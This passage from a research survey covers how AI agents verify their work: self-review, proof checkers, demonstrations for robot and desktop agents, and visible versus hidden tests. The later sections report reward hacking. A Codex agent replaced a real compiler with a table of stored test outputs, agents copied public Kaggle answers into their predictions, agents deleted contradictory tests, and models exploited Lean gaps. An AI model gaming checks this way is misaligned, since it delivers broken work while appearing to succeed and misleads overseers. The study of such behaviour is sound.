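The failures in Liu and colleagues' mathematics experiment also fit this explanation. In a set of olympiad problems in algebra and number theory, self-review cut failures due to arithmetic mistakes from nine to four. In a set of counting problems, three failures came from misunderstanding the question, and all three remained after the review. In one, the model had invented an operation that the problem did not allow. The numbers are small, but one would expect this difference, because arithmetic mistakes are usually slips, which a model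 may well correct when it goes through its work again. A misunderstanding is more like a convention error, because the model repeats the same wrong idea in every review.

A second agent does not automatically solve the problem. Wan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification*, tested checkers for research agents, which answer questions by searching the web. When they asked an agent only to judge whether an answer was right, it tended to solve the whole task again and was prone to the same errors as the first agent. It rejected 48 per cent of the wrong answers. A second agent can avoid the first agent's misunderstanding if it reads the task differently or tries an input that the first did not think of, as happened with the log lines and the COBOL program, but not if both agents have only the misleading text to work from.

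### Checks against something outside the agent

A check is more likely to catch a misunderstanding if its result does not depend on what the agent believes. The most common check of this kind is running code. In a log published by Luo and colleagues, an agent had to complete a formal proof that n + m equals m + n. Its first version looked finished, but the proof-checking program rejected a step and printed the two expressions that did not match, so the agent could see where the proof was wrong. The agent replaced the step and ran the program again, and the proof passed.

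Consulting a source works similarly. Wan and colleagues designed a checker that searches a research agent's log for risky steps, such as a claim taken from a second-hand source, and turns them into at most three narrow questions that it can look up, instead of solving the task again. This checker rejected 71 per cent of the wrong answers, compared with 48 per cent for the agent that solved everything again and 14 per cent for a version that looked nothing up. When agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet could use its feedback to try again, their accuracy on GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, rose from about 52 to 60 per cent after four rounds. Accuracy then fell slightly in later rounds because the checker also rejected some correct answers. In the test of the checker alone, a quarter of its rejections were mistaken.

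The timing of the comparison also seems to matter. The search in *Vestrum* dropped the auditors of finished answers but kept a check that ran whenever the agent saved a note and compared the note with its source passage. In development, this check flagged and repaired 17 of 18 notes. The agent can then use a correct note for every later question, while an auditor of final answers has to find the same mistake each time.

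Another check that the search kept comes close to a known-answer check. In the benchmark UltraHorizon, an agent experiments in an unfamiliar environment to discover its hidden rules. The harness replays the logged observations and lets the agent commit to a rule only if the rule accounts for all of them. Each observation works like a reference answer that the agent obtained by experiment. On the tasks where Parashar and colleagues tested this, turning the replay off lowered the score from 70.8 to 64.1 out of 100. An early version of the check did badly when used alone, because in four of six practice runs the agent could not write any rule that passed. The agent did better when the harness also gave it tables of the observations.

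A proof checker such as Lean gives the strongest guarantee, because it confirms that each step of a formal proof follows from the rules of logic. But it cannot confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. Experts who reviewed two collections of formal problems for Liu and colleagues found about 35 statements that did not match the original. One problem was to find all numbers that satisfy an inequality, but its formal version required only a proof that every such number lies in a certain range. Lean would accept that proof even if some numbers in the range did not satisfy the inequality.

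Some of the models that Liu and colleagues tested exploited a similar gap. When a problem asked them to fill in an answer and prove it, they sometimes copied the problem's conditions into the answer. For example, "The numbers that satisfy the inequality are those that satisfy the inequality" is easy to prove, and Lean accepts it.

### Mistakes that only a known answer would reveal

Many of the errors that survive self-checking can be caught without a known answer. Kimi-K2.7-Code was asked to fix a document's layout by swapping certain words. It confirmed that the document compiled but missed that some of its substitutions were invalid. Checking each substitution against the task's requirements would have caught this. A more imaginative test would have been enough to catch the missed log line.

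The refund mistake is different because the fee script runs without errors, the totals add up, and the price list doesn't specify whether a refunded sale counts. A critic would have the same price list and could at best point out that it is ambiguous. If the agent can't ask the company, it needs at least one correct fee for a merchant with refunds. The same is true of other unwritten conventions, such as how a department rounds or which of two plausible definitions of an active customer it uses. Egg and colleagues observed that agents failed more often on rules that the documents only implied, which suggests that such errors are common in data analysis.

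None of these experiments measured how many of the remaining failures came from unwritten conventions, but they do limit how much worked answers could add. In the study by Luo and colleagues, the best agents finished 79 per cent of their runs correctly without worked answers, which could therefore add at most 21 points. The actual gain would probably be much lower, because terminal tasks vary widely and the answer to one may be little guide to the conventions of the next. Worked answers could help more with a batch of 200 merchants under one price list, because one misread rule can make dozens of fees wrong.

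## Experiments that add or remove worked examples

Worked examples can raise an agent's score in two ways, and most experiments measure only one. The agent can infer from the bakery's correct fee of €700 that the company wants a fee on all sales, including refunded ones. It can also test its script against that number.

*Specifications for Humans, Agents, and Tooling* (2026) describes BAPI, a specification language in which developers can give an example to an AI agent before it writes any code, or run the same example as a test on the finished code. The paper illustrates this with a routine that sorts a list of numbers. Developers commonly specify that the output must be in order but forget to require that it contain the same numbers as the input, so a routine that always returned 1, 2, 3 would meet the specification. An example in which 5, 9, 4 becomes 4, 5, 9 makes the missing requirement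 clear to an agent that reads it, and the faulty routine fails when someone runs the example as a test.

### A robot programmer with and without demonstrations

The most informative comparison comes from robotics. In *Encore* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent wrote programs to control a robot arm. The agent always received a one-sentence description of the task, along with zero, one or three demonstrations, which were recordings of a person steering the robot by remote control. The model, tools, practice budget and final test stayed the same.

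A program condenses the raw recording into a pack of evidence, which the agent gets instead of the recording. The pack contains camera images from the moments when the gripper opened or closed, or when the arm sharply changed direction. It also contains a table of the gripper's movements, the path of the arm and every command the operator gave. The agent has to interpret these data itself. For example, the table lists when the gripper opened, but not whether it was letting go of something. The program also removes the simulator's record of where the objects were, so the agent has to find them in the camera images.

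The agent examines the pack with analysis code it writes itself. It then writes a program that reads the cameras and moves the arm, tries it in a simulator on 15 practice layouts, studies what went wrong and revises. Finally, it freezes one version, which the researchers run 50 times on layouts the agent has never seen. The language model plays no part in these runs, so it can't correct the program's mistakes.

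According to the paper, neither the agent nor its program receives the benchmark's verdict on whether a run succeeded. The program has to infer success from measurements such as how far the gripper closed. The agent therefore can't run a known-answer check in the strict sense. It sees how a person did the task or a related one, and it tests its own program by observing what the robot does. However, the paper also describes an agent without demonstrations that opened two wrong drawers during practice and saw the benchmark reject both, so at least some verdicts may have reached the agents while they practised.

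### A better start and nearly the same finish

The main tests came from LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that alters simulated household tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. In 30 of the tasks, the objects and furniture are in new places. In another 30, the scene is familiar but the goal is new. For this second set, the agent gets demonstrations of two related tasks, neither of which shows the goal, and has to combine parts of each.

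The agent's first program worked on at least one practice layout in 18 of 30 tasks with new instructions when it had three demonstrations, and in one when it had none. On the tasks with new layouts, the figures were 11 and zero. The agent wrote these first programs before it had seen any of its own programs run, so the difference comes from what it learned by reading the demonstrations.

Practice then removed most of the difference. The frozen programs succeeded in 2,889 of 3,000 scored runs (96.3 per cent) with three demonstrations and in 2,846 (94.9 per cent) without any, a difference of 1.4 percentage points. The agents without demonstrations had measured for themselves most of what the recordings contained, such as where to grip an object and where to put it down. They typically wrote six versions of a program, compared with four for the other agents, but took only slightly longer per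 task, about 33 minutes compared with 31, because the other agents spent part of the time they saved reading the pack.

With one demonstration, the programs succeeded in 2,791 runs, 55 fewer than with none. Two of the 60 tasks account for 50 of the lost successes. Only one agent worked on each task in each condition, so two unlucky agents could explain most of the drop. Chance could also explain the 43-run lead for three demonstrations, since a single task can contribute more than 43 runs.

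### The drawer and the plate

On two of the tasks, the programs from one condition succeeded every time and those from the other never did. One of these tasks was to open the bottom drawer of a cabinet, and the demonstrations showed someone opening the middle drawer. Without demonstrations, the agent went through 33 versions of its program. The robot's hand was too tall to fit under the handle, and its closed fingers were too thick to slip behind it. The agent concluded that the robot could not get hold of the handle. Its final program opened the other two drawers instead and scored 0 out of 50.

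The agent with three demonstrations also failed to grip the handle at first. It then noticed that the operator had kept the wrist tilted and pushed down as well as outward throughout the pull. Its new program rested the open fingertips on top of the handle, pressed down and dragged. The bottom drawer opened in all 50 runs.

To find out when a demonstration is indispensable, Kang and colleagues tested eight more tasks with drawers, a microwave and a stove. On seven, agents did as well or nearly as well without the operator's recorded movements. The exception was again opening a bottom drawer, where agents succeeded in all 50 attempts with the recordings and in none without them. An ordinary grip also fails on the microwave, but the door forces the robot's fingers apart, and from that an agent without demonstrations worked out that it had to hook the door instead. At the drawer, the gripper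 closes on air, and nothing in the measurements indicates why. The refund mistake in the fee example gives the agent just as little to investigate.

The other extreme result, on the task of putting a plate on top of the cabinet, favoured the agent without demonstrations. The agent with three demonstrations never held the plate long enough to carry it. It decided that no workable grip would reach the cabinet, gave up after 11 versions and scored 0 out of 50. The agent without demonstrations kept going for 23 versions, found a grip that lifted the plate along an arc, and scored 50. With only one agent in each condition, it is impossible to tell whether the demonstrations misled the first agent or it gave up too soon.

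### Instructions that leave out the goal

Practice can't replace a demonstration if the agent doesn't know what it should be practising. RoboDojo, a benchmark for two-armed robots, includes instructions such as "Build a tower using the wooden blocks and wooden boards", but its judge accepts only a particular structure. On tasks of this kind, programs written with three demonstrations succeeded in 95 of 450 scored runs, and programs written without demonstrations never succeeded. All 95 successes came from four tasks, and on each of these the agent without demonstrations had learned to handle the objects but could not tell what to build. One wrote in its notes that "the manipulation is solved; the target structure is not known". The agents with demonstrations could see the finished structure in the images.

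| Test in *Encore* | Scored runs | Successes with no demonstration | With one | With three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 altered LIBERO-PRO tasks | 3,000 | 2,846 | 2,791 | 2,889 |
| Bottom drawer | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Plate on the cabinet | 50 | 50 | 41 | 0 |
| RoboDojo tasks, mostly with unstated goals | 450 | 0 | 40 | 95 |

More demonstrations did not always help on RoboDojo either. The agent with one demonstration succeeded 40 times, and 31 of those successes came from a task that involved arranging objects by number. The agent with three demonstrations scored zero on that task.

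On 12 further RoboDojo tasks, some agents received only the images from the three demonstrations, without positions, gripper readings or commands. The images were enough for pressing numbered buttons, where the agent only has to see which buttons to press. Agents with images alone succeeded 50 times out of 50, as did agents with the full pack, while agents without demonstrations never succeeded. When stacking three blocks, agents succeeded 43 times with the full pack, 10 times without demonstrations and never with images alone. The agent with only images could see the right grip but didn't have its measurements, and it used up its practice trying to reconstruct them. In tic-tac-toe, agents succeeded 21 times with images alone and 5 times with the full pack, because the agent with the full pack also copied the demonstrator's pauses between turns and ran out of steps.

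### Demonstrations without testing

Kang and colleagues also let agents keep the demonstrations but stopped them from testing and repairing their programs. On nine LIBERO-PRO tasks, successes fell from 440 to 117 out of 450. Agents that could only read the demonstrations often finalized programs with faults they would have found in a practice run.

The size of this fall is uncertain because both groups worked under an earlier version of the instructions, under which agents on different tasks shared a file of notes. Notes from agents that had tested their programs were probably more useful than notes from agents that had not, which would have widened the gap between the groups. The file seems unlikely to explain most of the loss of 323 successes, but nobody has repeated the comparison without it.

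The file did distort another result. When Kang and colleagues first ran the 60-task comparison, the agents with demonstrations succeeded in 252 more runs than those without, an uplift of eight percentage points. After the researchers removed the file and reran the comparison, the agents with demonstrations scored about the same as before, but their lead shrank to 43 runs. The original uplift had come largely from the file, which had nothing to do with the worked examples, so the paper no longer presents it as an effect of demonstrations.

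The form of the demonstrations may also matter. ASPIRE, another system in which an agent writes and repairs robot programs, succeeded in 431 of 500 runs without demonstrations. When given the same three demonstrations as raw data files, it succeeded in 437, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Rules that an agent cannot guess

Worked examples help much more on tasks that an agent can hardly solve without being shown how. *ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 160 such tasks, 110 on computers and 50 with a simulated robot. Each task has an ordinary goal and an arbitrary rule about how to reach it. For instance, the agent may have to rewrite a notification in a particular letter case or stack objects in an unusual order. The agent gets the rule as a written description, as a video of someone applying it, or not at all.

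On 37 of the computer tasks, the model GPT-6 Astra succeeded 5 per cent of the time without the rule, 68 per cent with the description and 76 per cent with the video. The video raised the success rate by 70 points, far more than the 1.4 points in *Encore*, largely because the researchers picked rules that nobody could infer from the goal. The unaided score therefore had to be close to zero, as it would be on any task built to need a private rule document. Most office work lies somewhere between such tasks and the LIBERO-PRO tasks that an agent can figure out by practising.

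Agents often failed even with the rule. Before the agents started work, Liu and colleagues asked them a multiple-choice question about the rule in the video. GPT-6 Astra answered 97 per cent of these questions correctly for computer tasks and 98 per cent for robot tasks, but completed only 58 per cent of the computer tasks and 20 per cent of the robot tasks. GLM-5.3-Flash, a weaker model, answered every robot question correctly but completed only 6 per cent of the robot tasks. These failures limit how much any example can help by clarifying the rule.

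Older models had more trouble stating a rule than applying one. In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six models pairs of inputs and outputs and asked them to state the rule connecting each input to its output. The models were worse at this than at applying a rule they were given. Progress since then probably explains only part of the contrast with newer models, because the tasks also differed. Choosing a rule from a list is easier than stating one, and applying a rule to a short list of numbers is easier than steering a robot.

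The *ICLWorld* experiments also show how an agent can seem to learn a rule when it has only copied a demonstration. On 13 computer tasks, the four weaker models succeeded 85 per cent of the time when the task was identical to the one in the video, but only 46 per cent when the rule stayed the same and the data changed. The success rate of the two strongest models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, fell only from 100 to 88 per cent. When the models were given a written rule instead, they had nothing to copy, and success rates stayed about the same when the data changed.

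### Demonstrations of office and desktop work

In several experiments on desktop work, the agent sees a demonstration of the same task it is graded on, so much of its success may come from copying. For *Instruction Agent*, Li, Hultquist and colleagues (2025) recorded a person doing each of 20 tasks. A model turned each recording into written steps, and the agent followed them one by one. The agent completed 12 of the 20 tasks, while three leading agents of the time had completed none.

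That comparison exaggerates the value of a demonstration, because the researchers drew the 20 tasks from 130 that all three agents had failed, which guaranteed the three scores of zero. Agents' results vary from run to run, so these agents would probably have completed some of the tasks on another attempt. Li and colleagues did not run their own agent without demonstrations, so their result does not show how much the demonstrations helped. They did measure the value of checking each step. When they removed both the component that compared the screen before and after every action and the one that undid mistakes, the agent completed 8 tasks instead of 12.

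Testing demonstrations on tasks that an agent has already failed can exaggerate their benefit if those failures are treated as a baseline of zero. In *UI-Mate*, Ding, Dou and colleagues (2026) at Tencent picked 30 desktop tasks that their agent had failed without a demonstration. They reran the agent five times on each task, still without a demonstration, and it averaged 40 out of 100, though partial credit or a larger step budget may account for some of that score. With a demonstration, it scored 66. Assuming a baseline of zero would have made the gain look like 66 points instead of 26.

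The same paper contains the experiment closest to ordinary office work. Its 33 tasks each involve three to five applications, such as e-mail, a spreadsheet and a customer database. The agent attempted each task three times with a demonstration and three times without. With a demonstration, 35 per cent of runs were right in every detail, compared with 17 per cent without. The agent also took more steps with a demonstration, 216 on average instead of 173, because without one it often stopped partway through the job.

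These were again demonstrations of the graded tasks, made by a stronger agent. The researchers left out answers such as data values, but the agent still had a route known to work. Ding and colleagues also recorded people doing tasks related, but not identical, to 45 graded tasks. In a pilot with ten of these, the demonstrations helped on balance after the researchers repeated the demonstrated steps to match the number of records in the new task, but the results were too unstable for a firm conclusion.

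*SCUBA* (2025) tested agents on tasks in the business software Salesforce, with and without a demonstration of the same task or a similar one. With demonstrations, an agent using GPT-5 in a browser improved from 51 to 54 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4, which operated the whole desktop, improved from 27 to 48 per cent. Agents that already did well gained less. The exact gains are uncertain because the two conditions may not cover the same tasks. The percentages with demonstrations are consistent with a set of about 260 tasks, and those without are consistent with the full 300. In *OS-Marathon* (2026), an agent using GPT-5 completed 25 per cent of the subtasks in long, repetitive desktop jobs without a demonstration and 41 per cent with one.

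### When worked solutions lower the score

A worked example can also distract a model from the problem it is solving. *From Harm to Help* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) tested five open reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The largest had 32 billion parameters, which is small compared with leading models. The problems came from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. For each problem, the researchers searched a large collection for the most similar solved problems and put them in the prompt with complete, high-quality reasoning. Every model did worse on both tests than it did with no example. On the mathematics problems, accuracy fell by roughly 6 to 16 per cent with one worked solution and by up to 35 per cent with three.

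The models sometimes copied steps from a solution just because its wording resembled the new problem's. In other cases they failed to adapt the method. In one problem, people had to be seated so that nobody had a neighbour on both sides. The worked solution was for a problem in which no two people could sit next to each other, and the model applied that stricter rule to the new problem.

Wang and colleagues got better results by having the model first compare the worked problem with the new one, write down which techniques carried over, and then solve the new problem without access to the worked solution. With this procedure and a round of self-revision, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 12 points higher on the mathematics problems than with no example. Some of that gain may come from the self-revision.

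Other examples have helped models of similar size. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of fruit names produced by a random walk across a hidden grid and asked them which fruit lay two steps to the right of another. Demonstrations with the same fruits in different places raised accuracy, and more demonstrations raised it further. Similar demonstrations improved results on visual puzzles, web tasks and the board game Othello. The choice of examples may explain why these results differ from those of Wang and colleagues, who deliberately chose solutions that resembled the new problem. A model that copied an answer from one fruit grid to another would usually be wrong.

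In both papers, the models only read the examples. Copying is less likely in a known-answer check, where the agent attempts the example task before comparing its work with the answer.

### Showing the agent what is wanted, or letting it test

Some experiments change what the agent knows about the desired result without changing its ability to test its work. *GameAnything* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build computer games, includes reference material that shows details missing from the instructions. When the researchers withheld this material on 40 tasks, Claude Sonnet 5.5's overall score fell by 7.1 points. Its games lost mostly in content and appearance and worked about as well as before. The agent could still test whether a game ran, but it couldn't check whether the game matched what the researchers wanted. A weaker model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, also scored lower on how well its games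 worked, so references may help some agents make working games as well as improve content and appearance.

*SWE-Proof* (2026) examined how testing against a right or wrong idea of the goal affects agents that repair faults in real software. In one condition, the agents wrote a formal specification, which states exactly what the code must do, and had to prove that their repair met it. This did not help, because their specifications were often wrong. An agent that proves its code against its own mistaken specification is like the fee agent that tests its script against an expected fee of €676. When the researchers supplied the correct specification, the share of faults repaired rose from 85 per cent to between 94 and 96 per cent, depending on the proof software. Part of the gain came from learning which functions to change, but the specification raised the repair rate by 6.9 points more than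 that information alone. The correct specification both describes the goal and provides a test, so the experiment can't separate those two benefits.

No published experiment on office, data or research tasks seems to vary only whether the agent has reference answers. The demonstrations in the office experiments show the steps as well as the result, and NVIDIA's account of its agent for DABstep is a case report. The closest match is Cheng and colleagues' experiment with programming puzzles, in which some agents received only the correct answer to a practice problem. But answers should help most with unwritten conventions, and puzzles have few of them.

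*SAMULE* (Ge, Romeo and colleagues, 2025) used reference answers while training a system for tasks such as planning trips. After a failed attempt, a model compared the agent's plan with a correct one and wrote advice for the next attempt. A smaller model then learned to give such advice without seeing correct plans. The final system did better than earlier ones in which agents reflect on their failures, but it also differed from them in several other ways, so the result does not show how much the correct plans contributed. The agent also had no correct plans during the test, so it could not have used them to check its method.

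Researchers could use the fee example to measure the two benefits separately. One group of agents would get no answers, and a second would get the rules on refunds and large merchants in words. A third would learn only which of their own ten fees were right, and a fourth would see all ten correct fees after a first attempt. If the agents given the written rules did as well as those shown the correct fees, the company could write a clearer price list instead of collecting worked answers. If the agents shown the correct fees did better, the fees would have exposed mistakes that nobody had thought to write a rule about.

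## Experiments with visible and hidden checks

A fee script that matches all ten known answers may contain the company's rules, or only a table of ten fees. The company can find out which by running the script on other merchants. Several experiments do this on a larger scale. Agents try to pass visible checks, which they can run as often as they like, and the researchers then score the work with hidden checks.

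### Thirty programs and two sets of tests

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to write 30 programs, ranging from a reader for the JSON data format (about 1,500 lines of code) to the core of an operating system (about 110,000 lines). For each program, the agent received a written specification, some starter code and an average of 59 visible tests. The researchers hid another 93 tests per program from the agent.

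The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine features. When the task is to write a database, for example, one visible test joins two tables and another groups the rows of a table. A hidden test may join two tables, group the result and filter the groups in one query. The specification requires such combinations, and each task has a reference program that passes both sets of tests. Zhao and colleagues subtract the hidden pass rate from the visible one and call the difference the reward hacking gap. Reward hacking means raising a measured score without achieving what the score is meant to measure.

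The agents included OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.2-Codex, and Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6. A search program repeatedly prompted the agent to improve its code. Two of the three search programs favoured the version that passed the most visible tests. Over about 2,000 runs, most combinations of agent and search program came close to a perfect visible score, but their hidden scores varied widely. Claude Code's hidden pass rate was 43 to 48 points below its visible one with every search program. Longer searches did not reliably narrow the gap, and the worst gaps often widened.

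Larger programs had larger gaps. Zhao and colleagues found that the 90th percentile of the gap, which only a tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The worst gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those above 25,000. But length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), so it is a poor guide to any single result.

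Longer programs also had fewer visible tests per line of code. The short programs averaged 53 visible tests for 5,100 lines, or one per 96 lines. The long ones averaged 54 for 45,600 lines, or one per 840. Some of the trend may therefore be due to the visible tests covering so little of a long program, rather than to how agents behave on long jobs.

The largest gap between visible and hidden test scores that the paper describes in detail comes from a C compiler. Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, the established compiler, and stored the results in a table of 2,900 lines. Its program only recognised each test and looked up the stored output, so it passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. The search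 program discarded the real compiler because the table had a higher visible score.

### How much of the gap is cheating

Zhao and colleagues treat any gap between the visible and hidden pass rates as evidence that the agent gamed the visible tests, because the hidden tests add no new requirements. But a test that combines features is harder to pass than a test of one feature, so an honest programmer would have a gap too. Suppose an agent debugs each feature until it passes its visible test, and the feature then works in 90 per cent of other uses. If the faults are independent, a hidden test that combines three features passes with probability 0.9³, or about 73 per cent. The agent would then have a gap of about 27 points without gaming the tests.

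Something similar could happen in the fee example. An agent could have the right rules on refunds and on large merchants and still apply the wrong rate to a merchant with sales of €101,000 and refunds of €3,000, because those rules don't settle whether the company subtracts refunds when it decides who counts as large.

The paper's evidence suggests that unintentional mistakes explain much of the gap. Zhao and colleagues read a selection of the programs and found few deliberate exploits. Far more often, the features worked separately but not together, which the paper says was not deliberate hacking. In one database, the code for grouping rows could not find columns from a joined table, so the program passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones. Weaker models also had larger gaps, as one would expect if the gap partly measures programming ability.

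In a further experiment, the researchers added combinations of features to the visible tests. If an agent had neglected combinations only because nothing tested them, it should have improved. The gap fell from 35 to 9 points on one database task, but that task has only 11 hidden tests, so the change amounts to about three of them. The gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler and hardly moved on several other tasks. Zhao and colleagues conclude that some combinations are simply hard to program.

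They also tested the compiler from Carlini's project, which a team of Claude agents had developed against a different collection of tests.

| C compiler | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex's real compiler | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| Codex's table of stored outputs | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| Carlini's compiler | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |

Carlini's compiler failed about 50 of the 299 hidden tests. Nearly all the failures came from 61 tests with faulty programs, which a compiler should reject. One of these programs passes three numbers to a function that accepts two. The compiler passed over 97 per cent of the tests with valid programs that combine features. Zhao and colleagues call this reward hacking as well, but a simpler explanation is that the tests used during development contained only valid programs, so they could not reveal that the compiler accepted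 invalid ones.

A third set of tests could separate cheating from honest failure by checking single features with inputs the agent has not seen. A table of stored outputs would fail these tests, while a program whose features work separately but not together would pass them and fail only the tests that combine features. Another experiment could give some agents the specification without any visible tests. If they did better on the hidden tests than agents with visible tests, the visible tests would have done harm. They clearly did harm in the Codex run, where the hidden score fell from 43 per cent to zero when the search program switched to the table.

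Researchers can also read the code, or have a model read it. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) introduced a benchmark in which agents have opportunities to cheat, and reported explicit reward hacking by both Codex and Claude Code. According to Zhao and colleagues, AI judges detected hacking in that benchmark better than hidden tests did. This makes sense because a hidden test can show that a program is wrong but not why.

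### Wrong repairs that pass a test

Work can pass a visible check and fail a hidden one even if the agent never saw the visible check. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with 449 reported problems in real Python projects. Working from each problem's description, one system wrote a repair and another wrote a test, both using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Of the repairs, 229 passed the generated test, but 50 of those (22 per cent) failed the hidden tests. The first system had not revised its repairs against the generated test, so it could not have tailored them to it, and they passed because the test was too weak to expose their mistakes.

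Ahmed and colleagues then gave the model up to 15 rounds to revise each of the 220 repairs that had failed the generated test. It could change the repair, the test or both. Another 22 repairs then passed, but 14 of them failed the hidden tests. One of the other eight had been right all along, and two repairs that had been right became wrong, so the net gain was five correct repairs. A pass was much less trustworthy after revision, when 64 per cent of passing repairs were wrong, than at the first attempt, when 22 per cent were. Part of the difference probably arose because the model revised only the cases it had found difficult.

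When the model could not see the test and was told only whether its repair had passed, 13 of 18 newly passing repairs were still wrong. The sample is too small to tell whether hiding the test helped or hurt.

In a final experiment, the researchers revealed the project's real tests for each problem, which act as correct reference answers. Of the 223 repairs that passed them, 13, or 6 per cent, broke something else that had worked before. The earlier failures were of a different kind, so the two rates are not directly comparable, but they suggest that passing a correct visible check is less likely to be misleading than passing one the model wrote itself. The number of solved problems rose only from 229 to 243 out of 449. Both models in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, are old, and a current model might make better use of the real tests.

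### Faster code that saves no time

In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues describe an earlier study in which agents tried to speed up 43 GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips and do much of the computation in AI training. The visible check was how fast a kernel ran by itself, which the agents could measure. The hidden check was whether training a whole model became faster. Across all the configurations tested, 74 per cent of the results were faster on the visible check without any gain on the hidden one.

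That figure also mixes cheating with honest results. Some of the edits the researchers list are shortcuts, such as specialising a kernel for a few input sizes or turning off a computation that training needs. But if a kernel accounts for 2 per cent of training time, making it twice as fast saves only 1 per cent, which can easily be smaller than the variation between measurements. Zhao and colleagues would still count such a result as hacking if the measured training speed did not improve.

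A second part of the study avoids this problem because both checks measured the same thing. Agents wrote programs for ten scheduling, packing and similar problems. The visible check used a limited set of cases, and the hidden check used the full set. In 47 per cent of results, the visible score improved but the hidden one did not. Asking the agent to review its own work for signs of hacking each time its visible score improved was not a dependable safeguard. The hacking rate fell from 79 to 59 per cent on the kernels but rose from 44 to 65 per cent on the scheduling and packing problems.

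### Tests that contradict the task

*ImpossibleBench* rules out honest failure as an explanation by changing existing programming tasks so that the tests contradict the written description. An agent can pass only by departing from the description, for example by deleting a test. The pass rate therefore measures how often agents put the tests ahead of the instructions.

In a known-answer check, though, an agent should sometimes do that. The fee agent was right to give up its reading of the price list when that reading didn't produce the bakery's correct fee. If the price list had included an explicit rule that refunds reduce the fee, that rule would have contradicted the known fee, and the agent should have reported the contradiction. An agent can handle such cases better if the company says in advance whether the price list or the known fees take priority.

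### Answers left in the workspace

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing the Public Score*, measured how often agents copy reference answers available in their files. They adapted 34 machine-learning competitions from Kaggle, in which the agent had to train a model to make predictions, such as which passengers survived the Titanic. The workspace contained training data and a public test set with its correct answers. The researchers hid a private test set. After each round, a simulated user reported the public score and demanded a better one, for up to 30 rounds.

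The researchers ran 13 models three times on every task, for 1,326 runs in all. An AI judge found that the agent had exploited the public answers in 403 of them, or 30 per cent, though the paper's conclusion gives the number as 462. People also judged a sample of rounds, and the AI judge agreed with their majority verdict in 92 per cent of cases. Most of its errors were missed exploits. In about half of the exploitative rounds, the agent copied the public answers into its predictions, and in nearly half, it trained on them. Claude Opus 4.6 copied the answers on a task about locating characters in old Japanese texts and scored a perfect 1.00 on the public set and 0.00 on the private one.

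More capable models exploited the answers more often, with a rank correlation of 0.77 between private score and exploitation rate after five rounds. In *SpecBench*, the gap shrank as models became more capable. The two results are consistent if stronger models are better at both writing working programs and noticing shortcuts. They also suggest that the *SpecBench* gap should not be read as a measure of cheating.

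Chen and colleagues tested different wordings of the user's messages with four models on three tasks, which gives 12 runs per wording. By the fifth round, 3 of the 12 agents had exploited the answers when the user asked politely, compared with 9 when the user wrote demands with several exclamation marks. With abusive messages, the number was 5, so harsher language did not always lead to more cheating. The polite messages also asked for a "clean improvement", which may have discouraged shortcuts regardless of tone.

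Directly forbidding use of the public answers reduced exploitation the most. Under the standard demanding prompt, agents exploited the answers in all 12 runs. That fell to 9 runs when the prompt also described the answers as part of a held-out test set, and to one when it forbade using them for training, tuning or prediction. In one run with the prohibition, Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed copying the answers but dropped the idea after rereading the instruction. With only the test-set description, Claude Opus 4.6 decided not to train on the answers but then copied them into its predictions.

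The user in these experiments asked for a higher public score, and copying the answers raises it. A company that wants correct fees for 190 other merchants has no reason to give its agent that goal. It can tell the agent that the ten known fees are for finding mistakes in the method, that the script must not contain them, and that only the other 190 count. One run in 12 is a promising result for such an instruction, but the sample is small. The company would still be wise to check the script for stored fees.

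### Unlimited answers from the original program

Many of the failures above were possible because the agent had a small, fixed set of answers. In *ProgramBench*, the agent must rebuild a program and can run the original on any input, so it can get as many reference answers as its budget of 1,000 steps and six hours allows. Yang and colleagues wrote the hidden tests with another agent, which could read the original source code and kept adding tests for parts of the program that earlier tests had missed. A typical task has 770 hidden tests, and the agent solves the task only if its program passes all of them.

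In May 2026, none of the nine models tested solved any of the 200 tasks. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95 per cent of the tests on six tasks (3 per cent). About a week later, according to Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2* (2026), GPT-5.5 became the first model to solve a task. In June, O'Connell (2026) reported in *MirrorCode*, a similar benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, that AI can rebuild entire programs without seeing their source code. By October, researchers were using *ProgramBench* to compare teams of agents built on the newer GPT-5.6.

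Strict scoring also partly explains the zero in May. If a rebuilt program has a 99.9 per cent chance of passing each of 770 tests, and its errors are independent, it passes all of them only 46 per cent of the time. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) reports a similar pattern on the software platform Replit. Agents built 17 web products through a series of feature requests, and the finished products were then checked against hidden test plans. The three strongest models passed up to 98 per cent of the test plans but delivered a fully working product in at most 65 per cent of builds. With 32 test plans per product and a 98 per cent pass rate, about 52 per cent of builds would fully work if errors were independent. Over three releases of one model family, the share of fully working products on the public part of the benchmark rose from 3 to 53 per cent.

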